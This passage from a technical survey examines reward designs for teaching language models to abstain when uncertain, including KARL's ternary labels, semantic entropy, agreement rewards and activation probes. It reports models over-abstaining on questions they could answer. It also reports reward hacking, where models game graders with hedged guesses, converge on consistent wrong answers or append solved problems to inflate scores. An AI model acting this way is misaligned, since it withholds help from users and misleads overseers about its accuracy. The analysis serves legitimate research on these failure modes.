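
so the rule labels the question as known 83% of the time. In those groups it penalizes abstention, even though the model's answer is wrong four times out of five. Sixteen samples would raise the figure to 97%. Taking more samples gives a better measure of whether the model can ever find the answer, but makes the label less useful for deciding whether it should give one. Lucky guesses add to the problem, especially on multiple-choice questions.

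The group size therefore affects how cautious the model becomes. When one sample in a group abstains and all the others attempt an answer, KARL's rule gives the abstention a positive average advantage if the success rate p is below the threshold in this table. Training then favors abstaining. The last column gives the penalty λ that would set the same threshold under Chow's rule.

| Samples per question | Threshold for answering | Equivalent penalty for a wrong answer |
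|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

These figures are calculated from the rule, not taken from experiments in the KARL paper. By this calculation, a developer who doubles the group size to make the labels more accurate also makes the model more likely to guess.

The experiments support this only in part. With four samples instead of eight, accuracy fell from 42.7% to 32.2% and abstention rose from 40.6% to 56.8%. Gao and colleagues explain that small groups often miss a correct answer that the model could have given, so the rule labels too many questions as unknown. With 16 samples, abstention rose slightly, to 42.2%, when it should have fallen, and accuracy didn't improve. One possible reason is that few questions had success rates between the two thresholds. The difference is also small enough to be ordinary variation between training runs.

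Huang and colleagues reported that label accuracy rose with group size, from 78.4% with four samples to 89.7% with 16 on GSM8K. They also checked the trained model's abstentions against 64 fresh samples per question. For 82.6% of the GSM8K problems on which the model abstained, none of the 64 samples was correct. On MATH, the figure was 78.4%.

Their test counts the remaining abstentions as mistakes, but many may have been good decisions. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, but it should still abstain under most penalties for wrong answers. Failures to abstain are clearer mistakes. Across four benchmarks, the model abstained on only 66% to 73% of the questions it failed all 64 times, and gave no valid abstention on the rest, although its chance of being right was very low.

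Accurate labels are also not enough if nearly all of them are the same. Gao and colleagues built an easy training set from questions that the model had answered correctly about 90% of the time. At that rate, all eight attempts in a group would fail about once in 100 million groups. KARL's rule therefore labeled almost every question as known and penalized almost every abstention. The resulting model abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and answered 51.0% incorrectly. Training on hard questions, which the model had answered correctly about 10% of the time, gave nearly the same results as training on the standard set.

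### How abstaining changes the label

When a model abstains more often, it makes fewer attempts, so the group is less likely to contain a correct answer. A label made during training therefore depends on the behavior it is supposed to guide. The next table applies KARL's rule to a question that the model answers correctly in 10% of its attempts.

| Share of samples that abstain | Chance that a given sample is correct | Groups labeled unknown |
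|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 5% | 66% |
| 90% | 1% | 92% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row, so a model could collect more reward for abstaining without becoming more honest about what it knows. This is again arithmetic rather than a finding by Gao and colleagues.

Under KARL's rule, a model that always abstains earns the highest possible reward, +1, on every question, while a model that always answers and is right 60% of the time averages only +0.2. However, GRPO compares samples only within a group, so when all eight samples abstain, training doesn't push the model towards or away from constant abstention.

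The incentive to abstain comes from groups that mix abstentions with attempts. With one abstention among eight samples, training favors abstaining when the success rate of the attempts is below 0.22. The calculated threshold rises to 0.25 with four abstentions, 0.35 with six and 0.50 with seven. If the model gets a question right in 30% of its attempts, training encourages it to answer when four of the eight samples are abstentions, but to abstain when six are. A model that already abstains often can therefore become more likely to abstain on questions it would otherwise have learned to answer.

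The threshold never rises above 0.5, so this feedback alone shouldn't make the model abstain on questions it usually gets right. But the calculation treats each question separately, whereas in a real model an update for one question also changes the responses to others. Che and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a ternary reward without labels, and within ten updates it had stopped answering questions it could still solve. They attribute this partly to parameters shared between questions.

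They also explain why a common safeguard failed. Training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which should make an overcautious model abstain less. As abstention becomes nearly certain, both this corrective effect and the effect of the reward weaken. The experiment shows that abstention can spread to questions a model can answer, but it doesn't show that KARL's rule causes this. In the standard KARL runs, abstention settled well below 100%.

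### Keeping abstentions out of the estimate

Fixing the labels before training prevents the feedback, because later abstentions can't change them. But labeling KARL's 19,200 training questions with 256 samples each would take about 4.9 million responses, while one pass of training with groups of eight takes 153,600. The labels also go out of date. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that such labels describe the version of the model that produced the samples.

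Fixed labels based on many samples can also count too many questions as known. Wei and colleagues added their labels to a binary reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, which gives the same rewards as KARL's rule but with a fixed label. With retrieved documents, Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers fell from 47.7% to 38.3% on average across four benchmarks, and the model abstained on only about 12% of questions. Many questions with low success rates probably counted as known, so the model earned no reward for abstaining on them.

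Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, replace the yes-or-no label with an estimated success rate. Their method, AWA-RL, trains models that search Wikipedia before answering. It first samples a version of the model that doesn't abstain, to estimate the success rate p for each training question. During training, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, while the reward for abstaining starts at

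1 − p^γ

where the method raises any p below 0.05 to 0.05. The designer chooses γ, the "courage" factor, between 0 and 1. If p is 0.2, abstaining earns 0.8 with γ = 1 but only about 0.28 with γ = 0.2, so a smaller γ encourages more attempts.

An out-of-date estimate does less harm here because a correct answer always earns 1. Suppose the model's success rate on a question rises from 5% to 60% during training, but the reward for abstaining is still based on the 5% estimate. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns about 0.45 and answering earns 0.6 on average, so the model does better by answering. With γ = 1, abstaining earns 0.95, so the model still does better by abstaining.

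AWA-RL also compares the number of abstentions in each training batch with the number predicted from the original estimates. If the model abstains more than predicted, the reward for abstaining falls, reaching −1 when every sample is an abstention, so the model can't earn a high reward by refusing everything. This limits how often the model abstains across the batch but doesn't check that it abstains on the right questions.

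The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning it on examples of searching. With no reward for abstaining, the model abstained on 1.2% of questions, answered 55.2% correctly and was right in 55.9% of its attempts. With AWA-RL and γ = 0.2, it abstained on 19.2%, answered 52.9% correctly and was right in 66.2% of its attempts. With a fixed reward of 0.2 for abstaining, it was right in a similar share of its attempts, 64.9%, but answered only 48.8% of all questions correctly.

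Without the initial fine-tuning, a fixed reward of 0.05 led the model to abstain on 99.9% of questions. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards when it computes advantages, which helps explain how such a small reward could have such a large effect. In a group of eight with one abstention and seven wrong answers, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65 whether it earns 0.05 or 1. If the model starts out failing most searches, many groups will look like this.

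It is also possible to keep updating the estimate during training but leave abstentions out of it. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, estimate the success rate as

p̂ = correct answers / (correct answers + wrong answers).

In a group with one correct answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, p̂ is 0.25. KARL's rule would label the question as known and penalize the abstentions. TIAR computes the usual advantages from the plain ternary reward, then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention. Here it adds 0.5, which makes abstaining more likely. If all four answers were correct, it would subtract 1.

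Abstaining more often doesn't change the average value of p̂, so the model can't make a question look harder by declining to answer it. But fewer attempts make the estimate less precise. A model that abstains 90% of the time makes an average of 0.8 attempts in a group of eight, and 43% of groups contain no attempts. TIAR makes no adjustment in those groups, so it can't get a model that has stopped answering to start again.

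Pan and colleagues apply the adjustment after GRPO has scaled the rewards, because a higher reward for abstaining on hard questions would raise the group's average and so reduce the advantage of a rare correct answer. When they changed the reward directly, accuracy was 0.76 percentage points lower than with the plain ternary reward, while their score for abstention quality was 0.15 higher.

The final version of TIAR brought little clear benefit. Measured by that score, it beat the plain ternary reward on 17 of 31 test sets. If the two methods were equally good and the test sets were independent, TIAR would win at least that many about 36% of the time. Each result also came from a single training run on 656 questions. TIAR fixes a flaw in the label, but these tests don't show that fixing it produces a better model.

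A third approach is to require attempts. The training program could draw a separate group of samples with a prompt that forbids "I don't know", and use only those samples for the label. This would keep the estimates current without letting abstentions feed back into them, but it would require more sampling, and the model might perform differently under the new prompt. AWA-RL avoids the repeated sampling by forcing attempts only once, before training, but its estimates then go out of date.

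Developers can also remove abstention from training. Che and colleagues propose having the model answer every question and report its confidence, then withholding low-confidence answers after training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues train only for correct answers and use a separate confidence estimator to decide which to withhold. At the same answer rate, their best version's error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than that of a model trained with the plain ternary reward. This approach depends on a good confidence estimate. Training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals, so the researchers had to refit the estimator afterwards.

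### Answers that pass as abstentions

Every reward for abstaining depends on the grader recognizing an abstention. Gao and colleagues found that when a language model graded responses as correct, wrong or uncertain, training encouraged ambiguous answers. The grader could count an ambiguous response as correct if it contained the right answer and as uncertain if it didn't, so the model being trained could guess without being penalized for a wrong answer.

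If a grader counts a hedged guess, such as "Possibly Oasis, though it is hard to be sure," as correct when it is right and as an abstention when it is wrong, the model can earn more by hedging. Under a ternary reward with λ = 1, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns +0.2 on average if hedged and −0.6 if stated plainly, while an abstention earns 0. Hedging earns more on average than guessing plainly or abstaining whenever the chance of being right is between 0 and 1. The gain can be larger under KARL's rule, because in a group with no correct answer a hedged wrong guess would earn +1 instead of −1.

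Gao and colleagues responded by detecting abstentions separately. A program first searches each response for phrases such as "I don't know" and counts any match as an abstention. Only the remaining responses go to the language model, which decides whether they are correct. A hedged answer that contains the right name therefore no longer counts as correct if it includes one of these phrases.

This closes one loophole but leaves others. The program would count "Probably The Stone Roses, but I don't know" as an abstention, although the response gives the user a wrong name. In a group with no correct answer, it would earn +1. Milder hedges may not match the phrase list. On a test question about what type of database *Library Literature and Information Science* is, the KARL model called it "often a bibliographic or index database", and the grader marked this correct. A model trained on the plain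 ternary reward also described the database as an index, but added that it didn't know the specific type, so the program counted its response as an abstention.

REIN uses a stricter format. Its program looks for abstentions only in the final answer, ignoring doubts the model expresses while reasoning. A final answer that combines an abstention with a substantive answer is invalid and doesn't earn the reward for abstaining. Huang and colleagues found contradictory or malformed output in 53 of 3,220 test responses from the trained Qwen model, including 11 that combined an abstention with an answer. Treating these cases more generously changed each main score by less than one percentage point.

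The stricter format also has drawbacks. A list of phrases can miss refusals worded in unexpected ways, although 97% of the trained model's abstentions used exactly "I don't know". The format also does little to reward partial knowledge. A model that can recall only where the band came from might answer "A Manchester band, but I don't know which one." That is true and could help the user, but neither KARL nor REIN would reward it more for abstaining than a bare "I don't know".

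## Semantic entropy as a measure of ignorance

KARL and REIN need a reference answer to every training question. Such answers take work to collect, and most questions that users ask don't come with one. Semantic entropy, which needs no reference answers, measures how widely a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, on the theory that when a model lacks the relevant knowledge, its answers will be guesses and will vary.

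Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. In 2024, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it into a general test for unreliable answers, published in *Nature* as *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

### From sampled answers to a number

The program first samples several answers to the same question, usually ten. It then groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, which a language model judges. For the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into one group and "Lyon" starts another. Finally, the program computes

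H = −Σ p_j ln p_j

where p_j is the share of samples in group j and the sum runs over all groups. This version only counts answers. The main version also uses the probability that the model gave to each one, but Farquhar and colleagues found that counting worked about as well.

| Sampled answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten answers, split evenly between two cities | −2 × 0.5 ln 0.5 | 0.69 |
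| Ten identical wrong answers | −1 ln 1 | 0 |
| Eight different correct answers to "name a prime below 20" | −8 × (1/8) ln (1/8) | 2.08 |

Semantic entropy measures disagreement among answers, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for ignorance. The model in the second row is ignorant of the answer, yet its entropy is as low as possible. In the third row, every answer is right, but the entropy is three times as high as for the two cities.

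The mismatch remains even when a question has only one right answer. Suppose six of ten samples on the Boardwalk question name Oasis and the other four each name a different band, which gives an entropy of 1.23. If five name The Stone Roses and five name Happy Mondays, the entropy is 0.69. By Chow's rule with λ = 1, the model should answer in the first case and abstain in the second, but with an entropy threshold of 1 it would do the opposite.

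Token entropy applies the same formula as semantic entropy to the possible next tokens at one point in a response, so it also reflects uncertainty about wording. A model that always names Oasis may still split its probability between starting with "Oasis" and starting with "The band was". In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, training a model to abstain when information was missing raised its average token entropy from 0.40 to 0.84. The researchers interpret the rise as greater awareness of uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the model's answers differed more in meaning. If every sample had declined to answer and named the same missing fact, the semantic entropy would have been zero.

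### How well entropy detects wrong answers

Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gives G12D, although the prompt is the same.

They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and school mathematics. For each question, they treated one low-temperature answer as the model's real answer, then used ten additional, more varied answers to predict whether it was wrong. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random correct answer as more reliable than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

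| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

Grouping by meaning clearly helped, but with a score of 0.79, about one pair in five is still in the wrong order. Farquhar and colleagues call their results a lower bound because the test also counted errors that the method isn't meant to catch, such as misconceptions that a model learned from its training data and repeats every time. That defense is reasonable for a confabulation detector, but an ignorance label has to cover the repeated errors too, since they leave users no better off than confabulations do.

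Training data from Zhuang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPO*, give some idea of how common these errors are. They trained a model to answer questions about images and video, and sorted the questions by semantic entropy. In the tenth with the highest entropy, 63% of groups contained no correct answer, compared with 12% in the tenth with the lowest. Lower entropy therefore went with more correct answers, but a label that treated all the lowest-entropy questions as known would still be wrong at least 12% of the time. The 12% is a minimum because it leaves out groups with a wrong majority and a few correct answers. The rate of consistent error could also differ for text-only questions.

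Gemma's usual answer to the Volvo B58 question in *Inside-Out* is an error of this kind. If eight of ten samples named BMW, the entropy would be at most 0.64, which is lower than the entropy of the even split between two cities.

### Too few samples and bad groupings

Small samples make disagreement look smaller than it is, because rare answers often don't appear. The next table shows this effect for a model that gives two answers with equal probability, so its true entropy is 0.69. It also shows the highest entropy that each number of samples can produce, which occurs when no two answers agree.

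| Samples | Average estimate | Highest possible estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.58 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 2.30 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 3.00 |

A threshold therefore means little without the number of samples. At a threshold of 1.75, a program that draws five samples would never recommend abstaining. Small samples can also miss the correct answer. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that all ten of ten samples will be wrong, which gives an estimated entropy of zero.

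*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested semantic entropy with five samples on four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The measure gave correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones. This is weak evidence against it, because the study used only 50 questions in each of three subject areas, and the share of hallucinated answers varied 37-fold between areas. Differences between the areas may have produced the reversal. Few samples, weak models and poor grouping of answers are also possible causes, and the test doesn't separate them. Still, the result is a reason to check the measure on a given model before using it as a training signal.

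Grouping can separate answers that agree or combine answers that differ. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in separate groups and predicted a confabulation. If half of the samples had given each form, the entropy would have been 0.69, the same as for an even split between two different cities. A grouping model that misses the difference between G12C and G12D makes the opposite error and puts different answers in the same group.

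Longer responses need more preparation, because two biographies can agree on some facts and disagree on others. Farquhar and colleagues split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims and generated questions that each claim would answer. They compared each claim with three new answers to each of its questions. The number of judgments grows quickly, which matters more in training because the program would have to repeat them for every response.

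### Entropy as a training target

A designer could use semantic entropy as an ignorance label by choosing a threshold and rewarding the model for abstaining when entropy is above it and for answering when entropy is below it.

| Semantic entropy | Any answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | −1 | +1 |
| Below the threshold | +1 | −1 |

Nothing in this table depends on whether an answer is correct. The program could apply it to any user question, including ones no expert can answer. It would also give a reward of +1 for an error that the model repeats every time.

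In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) used supervised fine-tuning to teach Llama-3-8B to abstain when semantic entropy was high. They computed the entropy for each training question once, from ten answers sampled from the original model. They then trained the model to reply "I don't know the answer" to questions above an entropy threshold and to repeat its usual answer, right or wrong, to questions below it.

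The researchers tried nine thresholds between 0.25 and 2.25, which span almost the full range of possible policies. With ten samples, a single dissenting answer gives an entropy of 0.33, so at the lowest threshold any disagreement marks a question as unknown. At the highest, a question is marked as unknown only if all ten answers differ, since one matching pair lowers the entropy to 2.16. The researchers kept the threshold that performed best on validation questions. The method therefore needs reference answers to choose the threshold, though not to label the training questions.

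The entropy labels reduced a combined measure of wrong and missing answers by up to 30.1% for full-sentence answers and up to 8.7% for short ones, compared with *R-Tuning* and its variant that groups only identically worded answers. Grouping by meaning should matter most for full sentences because they allow more ways to say the same thing.

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, brought the idea into reinforcement learning. They built a baseline, GRPO-SE, that uses semantic entropy to decide which questions the model should decline. Their own method, FiSCoRe, scores each sample separately. The model always gives an answer and then adds "sure" or "unsure", and "unsure" counts as an abstention. In a group of ten samples, "sure" earns a reward of 1 if at least five share the answer's meaning, and "unsure" earns 1 if fewer do. A separate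 reward, with four times the weight, goes to answers that match the reference. FiSCoRe therefore loses the main advantage of semantic entropy, which is that it needs no reference answers.

The table gives Llama-3-8B's reliability score, out of 100, under each of the four methods. The score combines how well the model still answers questions it originally got right with how well it abstains on those it got wrong. All four methods trained the model on Pararel, a set of questions about factual relations.

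| Method | Pararel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R-Tuning* (labels from reference answers) | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning on semantic entropy | 76.6 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 31.0 |
| GRPO-SE | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| FiSCoRe | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |

On questions unlike the training set, both reinforcement learning methods did much better than fine-tuning. The choice of label mattered less than the training method. Labels from reference answers beat entropy labels on all four tests here, and on two of four with Qwen2.5-7B, which conflicts with Tjandra and colleagues' findings. Whether entropy makes better labels than grading is therefore unsettled, though it comes close at a lower cost. An and Xu attribute FiSCoRe's lead over GRPO-SE to judging samples one by one, but FiSCoRe's heavily weighted accuracy reward may explain part of the lead.

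Most other uses of semantic entropy in reinforcement learning do not change the reward. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes SEED-GRPO as rewarding correct answers and using entropy to adjust the updates. DEEPO gives the model part of a worked solution when entropy is high. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) orders training problems from lowest to highest entropy and treats the lowest-entropy problems as the easiest. Consistent errors do limited harm in these systems because a grader still determines the reward. A problem that the model always gets wrong is merely introduced too early or presented without a hint, as Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge.

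### When agreement is the reward

Some researchers go further and reward agreement itself, with the aim of improving accuracy rather than abstention. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, call their method EMPO, for Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization. The reward of a sample is the share of its group of samples that has the same meaning:

r_i = (number of samples that agree with sample i, including itself) / G

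Suppose that five of eight samples on the Boardwalk question name The Stone Roses, two name Oasis and one names James. The respective rewards are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, which GRPO scales into advantages of +0.76 for The Stone Roses, −1.07 for Oasis and −1.68 for James. Training therefore makes the model more likely to give the wrong answer, The Stone Roses, and less likely to give the correct one.

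In mathematics, the most common answer is right often enough for EMPO to work. EMPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five benchmarks from 30.7% to 48.1%, while GRPO with reference answers reached 46.8%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, a general 7B model rose from 32.1% to 50.1% with EMPO and to 54.5% with GRPO. EMPO failed on Llama 3 base models, whose answers were too inconsistent at the start to converge.

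Zhang and colleagues recognized that a model could earn this reward by settling on a frequent wrong answer without reasoning carefully. They therefore skip questions with very high semantic entropy, because the most common answer is unreliable, and questions with very low semantic entropy, because more training would only add overconfidence. But the filters depend only on entropy. The Boardwalk group above has an entropy of 0.90, in the middle of the possible range for eight samples, so filters that removed only the extremes would keep it. Once nearly all the model's answers were The Stone Roses, the lower filter would stop training on that question and leave the error in place.

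He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why agreement tends to grow whether or not it is correct. They analyze majority voting, which gives 1 to samples with the most common answer and 0 to the rest. If p is the probability of that answer, fully optimizing the reward for one round would change it to

p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, 83% and 93% in three rounds. Real updates go only part of the way each time, but as long as the same answer stays in front, its probability approaches 1. The formula contains no term for correctness.

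They then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with five rewards that need no reference answers. One of these, majority voting, compares answers across samples, while the other four use token probabilities within one response. He and colleagues did not include EMPO, although they classify it as a softer form of majority voting.

| Reward | What earns a high score | How training failed |
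|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Giving the group's most common answer | Slow decline in accuracy |
| Self-certainty | Next-token predictions far from uniform | Slow decline in accuracy |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole response | Very short responses |
| Token-level entropy | Low average token entropy | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |

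The last three failures follow from the formulas. Each extra token lowers the product of the token probabilities, which gives shorter answers an advantage. Averaging over tokens removes that advantage, but a model can then raise its average by repeating predictable words.

Majority voting has no such shortcut, and it initially matched training on reference answers, but later agreement kept rising while accuracy fell. He et al. varied the temperature, batch size, number of samples and other settings, and performance eventually declined in nearly every run. The most stable version of majority voting lasted about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data.

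Small datasets were an exception. Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 updates, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. In an extreme test, the researchers picked 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong. The model soon converged on wrong answers to these problems, yet its accuracy on two other mathematics benchmarks improved. By the end, its answers to the problems it got wrong nearly always matched one another, so semantic entropy would have marked those problems as known.

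### Ways to collect the reward without more honesty

A reward for low entropy can create consistent errors, and a reward for abstention can create disagreement. FiSCoRe's confidence reward can do both. Suppose six of ten samples name The Stone Roses and the other four each name a different band. If all ten are marked "sure", the six earn 1 and the four earn 0. The common answer gets an advantage of +0.82 and the others get −1.22, so training pushes the model toward The Stone Roses. If all ten are marked "unsure", the rewards are reversed. The rare answers get +1.22 and the common one gets −0.82, so training scatters the answers further. The model can therefore earn full reward with unanimous, sure answers or with scattered, unsure ones, whether or not it knows the correct answer.

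When An and Xu removed the reward for correct answers, the model abstained on almost every question, because it could earn the confidence reward with wrong answers that few other samples shared. Their choice of data probably contributed. They had discarded questions with an entropy below 1 before training, so "unsure" would often have been the rewarded label from the start. Adding the accuracy reward fixed the problem but brought back the need for reference answers.

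A reward that gives one label to the whole question, like GRPO-SE, gives the model less incentive to vary its answers. All the samples in a group share the label, and GRPO compares them only with each other, so an unusual answer gains no advantage over a common one. Abstentions can still distort the entropy estimate. If the program treats "I don't know" as an answer, ten abstentions form one group with an entropy of zero, and the rule penalizes the model for abstaining. If the program leaves them out, fewer answers remain for the estimate. FiSCoRe avoids both problems by requiring an answer every time.

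The model can also change how it words its answers so that they fall into one group. Zhang and colleagues first grouped free-form answers with DeBERTa, a small language model, and report that its poor judgments led to frequent reward hacking. They solved the problem by switching to a larger model trained to compare answers. But better comparison doesn't prevent vague answers. If every sampled answer is "a Manchester band", the answers mean the same thing and the entropy is zero, so the model earns the reward for knowing the answer without naming the band.

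### Entropy from a frozen model

All of these routes depend on the model's new answers affecting its own label. Tjandra and colleagues prevent this by computing entropy once, from the model before training.

Using a frozen model to score new responses doesn't give the same protection. Zhao and colleagues tried this with self-certainty, the token-level measure from the table above. After about 100 updates, the model in training began to append a second, already solved problem to its answers. The frozen model gave these longer responses higher scores, and accuracy collapsed. When the current model scored its own responses, it didn't start adding solved problems, although He and colleagues' longer experiments suggest that self-certainty would eventually have failed there too.

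A frozen label, like the fixed labels that Wei and colleagues used, goes out of date if the model learns the answer during training. A question that the original model answered consistently also stays marked as known after the model forgets the answer.

The frozen label also indicates only whether to answer, not what the answer should be. On a question marked as known, a reward without reference answers must either accept any answer or require the original model's usual one. The first option rewards nonsense, and the second penalizes the model for correcting an error it used to make every time. Recomputing the entropy at intervals would keep the label current as the model learns, but each new estimate would come from a model that the reward had already begun to change.

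## Labels read from a model's internal activations

Labels based on failed samples or semantic entropy come from the answers a model writes. A probe instead uses the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes text. At each token, every layer produces a list of these numbers, often several thousand long. The probe takes such a list and predicts something from it, such as whether the model's answer will be correct. Running a probe takes almost no compute compared with drawing extra samples, which makes it attractive as a source of ignorance labels.

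### How researchers train a probe

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest kinds of probe. They gave a model a trivia question and saved the activations of one layer at the question's last token, before the model had written anything. Then they let the model answer and compared the answer with the reference. They averaged the activations for questions the model got right (μ_true) and for questions it got wrong (μ_false), and took the direction from one average to the other:

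w = μ_true − μ_false

A new question with activations h gets a score for its position along this direction, measured from the midpoint μ of the two averages:

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / |w|

Suppose the activations were just two numbers, averaging (4, 3) for correct answers and (0, 0) for wrong ones. Then w is (4, 3), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2, 1.5). A question with activations (3, 4) scores (1 × 4 + 2.5 × 3)/5 = 2.3, so the probe predicts a correct answer. A question with activations (1, 0) scores −1.7, so the probe predicts a wrong answer.

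Many other probes use logistic regression, which fits the direction to the labels and also outputs a probability. Researchers test the probe on questions held back from its training and usually score it with the ranking measure used for semantic entropy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes need little data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from 160 questions, and 2,560 questions worked as well as about 48,500.

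Every label in this process comes from the grader, so the probe is not an independent source of truth. It learns whatever distinguishes the answers the grader accepted from those it rejected. Random grading mistakes partly cancel out, so the probe can be more accurate than its labels, but systematic mistakes don't. If a grader rejects every answer written as a fraction, such as "45/2 degrees" for 22.5°, the probe can learn to mark questions that lead to fractions as unknown. Testing the probe against the same grader would not expose the problem, because reproducing the grader's mistake would count as a success.

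### What the probe predicts

Researchers have trained probes to predict three properties. The last column of the table shows what a perfect probe would output for a model that always answers the Boardwalk question with "The Stone Roses".

| Property | Where the activations come from | Training label | Result for "The Stone Roses" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of a given answer | The end of the answer | The grader's verdict on that answer | Wrong |
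| Whether the model will answer correctly | The end of the question | The grader's verdict on the answer that follows | Not known |
| Semantic entropy | The end of the question or the answer | High or low disagreement among sampled answers | Low entropy, so apparently known |

A probe that predicts, before a model answers, whether the answer will be correct is the closest match to an ignorance label. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained such probes on trivia questions for six open models. For the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, the probe scored 0.83 on new trivia questions, 0.88 on which country a city is in, and 0.71 on people's birth years. Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions although the prompt asked for an answer. The probe outputs for these questions were even lower than for the ones the models got wrong, which suggests that the probe reflects something like confidence.

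Those labels record whether a single answer was correct, while Chow's rule needs the success rate. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tried to predict the success rate on competition mathematics from activations. Predicted and measured rates had correlations of 0.40 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect ordering of the problems. The same activations predicted how hard the problems were for human students much better, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. A probe meant to find what a model can't solve could therefore be picking up what people find hard. It must also pick up something else, because the probe trained on the model's own results predicted the model's failures better than the human difficulty ratings did.

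Longer reasoning makes prediction harder. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, from low to high, its accuracy with majority voting rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's score fell from 0.78 to 0.64. One likely reason is that the result depends more on computation the model hasn't yet done when the probe reads the activations. A more flexible probe still scored 0.76 at the high setting, so some of the information was present but harder for the simple probe to use. When predicting the success rate, however, the flexible probe did worse than the simple one, with a correlation of only 0.11 at the high setting. The measured rates were also rough because they came from five samples per problem for this model, so even an ideal probe could not have matched them exactly.

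### Probes for semantic entropy

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict how much a model's answers to a question would differ in meaning. For each question, they saved the activations from one ordinary answer, then sampled ten answers with more randomness and computed their semantic entropy. They split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups, choosing the cut-off that minimized the spread within each group. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the group from the activations. Training requires no reference answers, and the trained probe can be used without sampling extra answers.

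The probes separated high from low entropy with scores between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. They did only slightly worse when they used activations from before the answer. To check that the probe responded to uncertainty, the researchers added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training data included no such passages. Some of the highest scores are less impressive because they came from a set of biology questions with many yes-or-no items. Such items usually have low entropy, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the form of the question.

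Kossen and colleagues also used the probes to detect wrong answers. Entropy probes and correctness probes did about equally well on the datasets used in training, but on new datasets the entropy probes scored between 0.02 and 0.11 higher on average. Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy is easier to predict because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the outside world. A correctness probe may instead learn which topics the model is good at in one dataset, which is of little help in another.

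Entropy computed from samples still detected errors better than the probe did. Like semantic entropy, an entropy probe misses wrong answers that the model gives every time.

Later work has tried to reduce the computation that semantic entropy requires, with and without probes. *SEReDeEP* (2025) uses the probes to score answers based on retrieved documents, and reports a precision loss of about 10%. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) still samples answers but estimates the entropy with Bayesian statistics, which takes 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance. In reinforcement learning with GRPO, a probe saves less computation than it would for a deployed model, because training already draws a group of samples for each question. The probe would mainly save the work of comparing their meanings.

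### Questions unlike the training data

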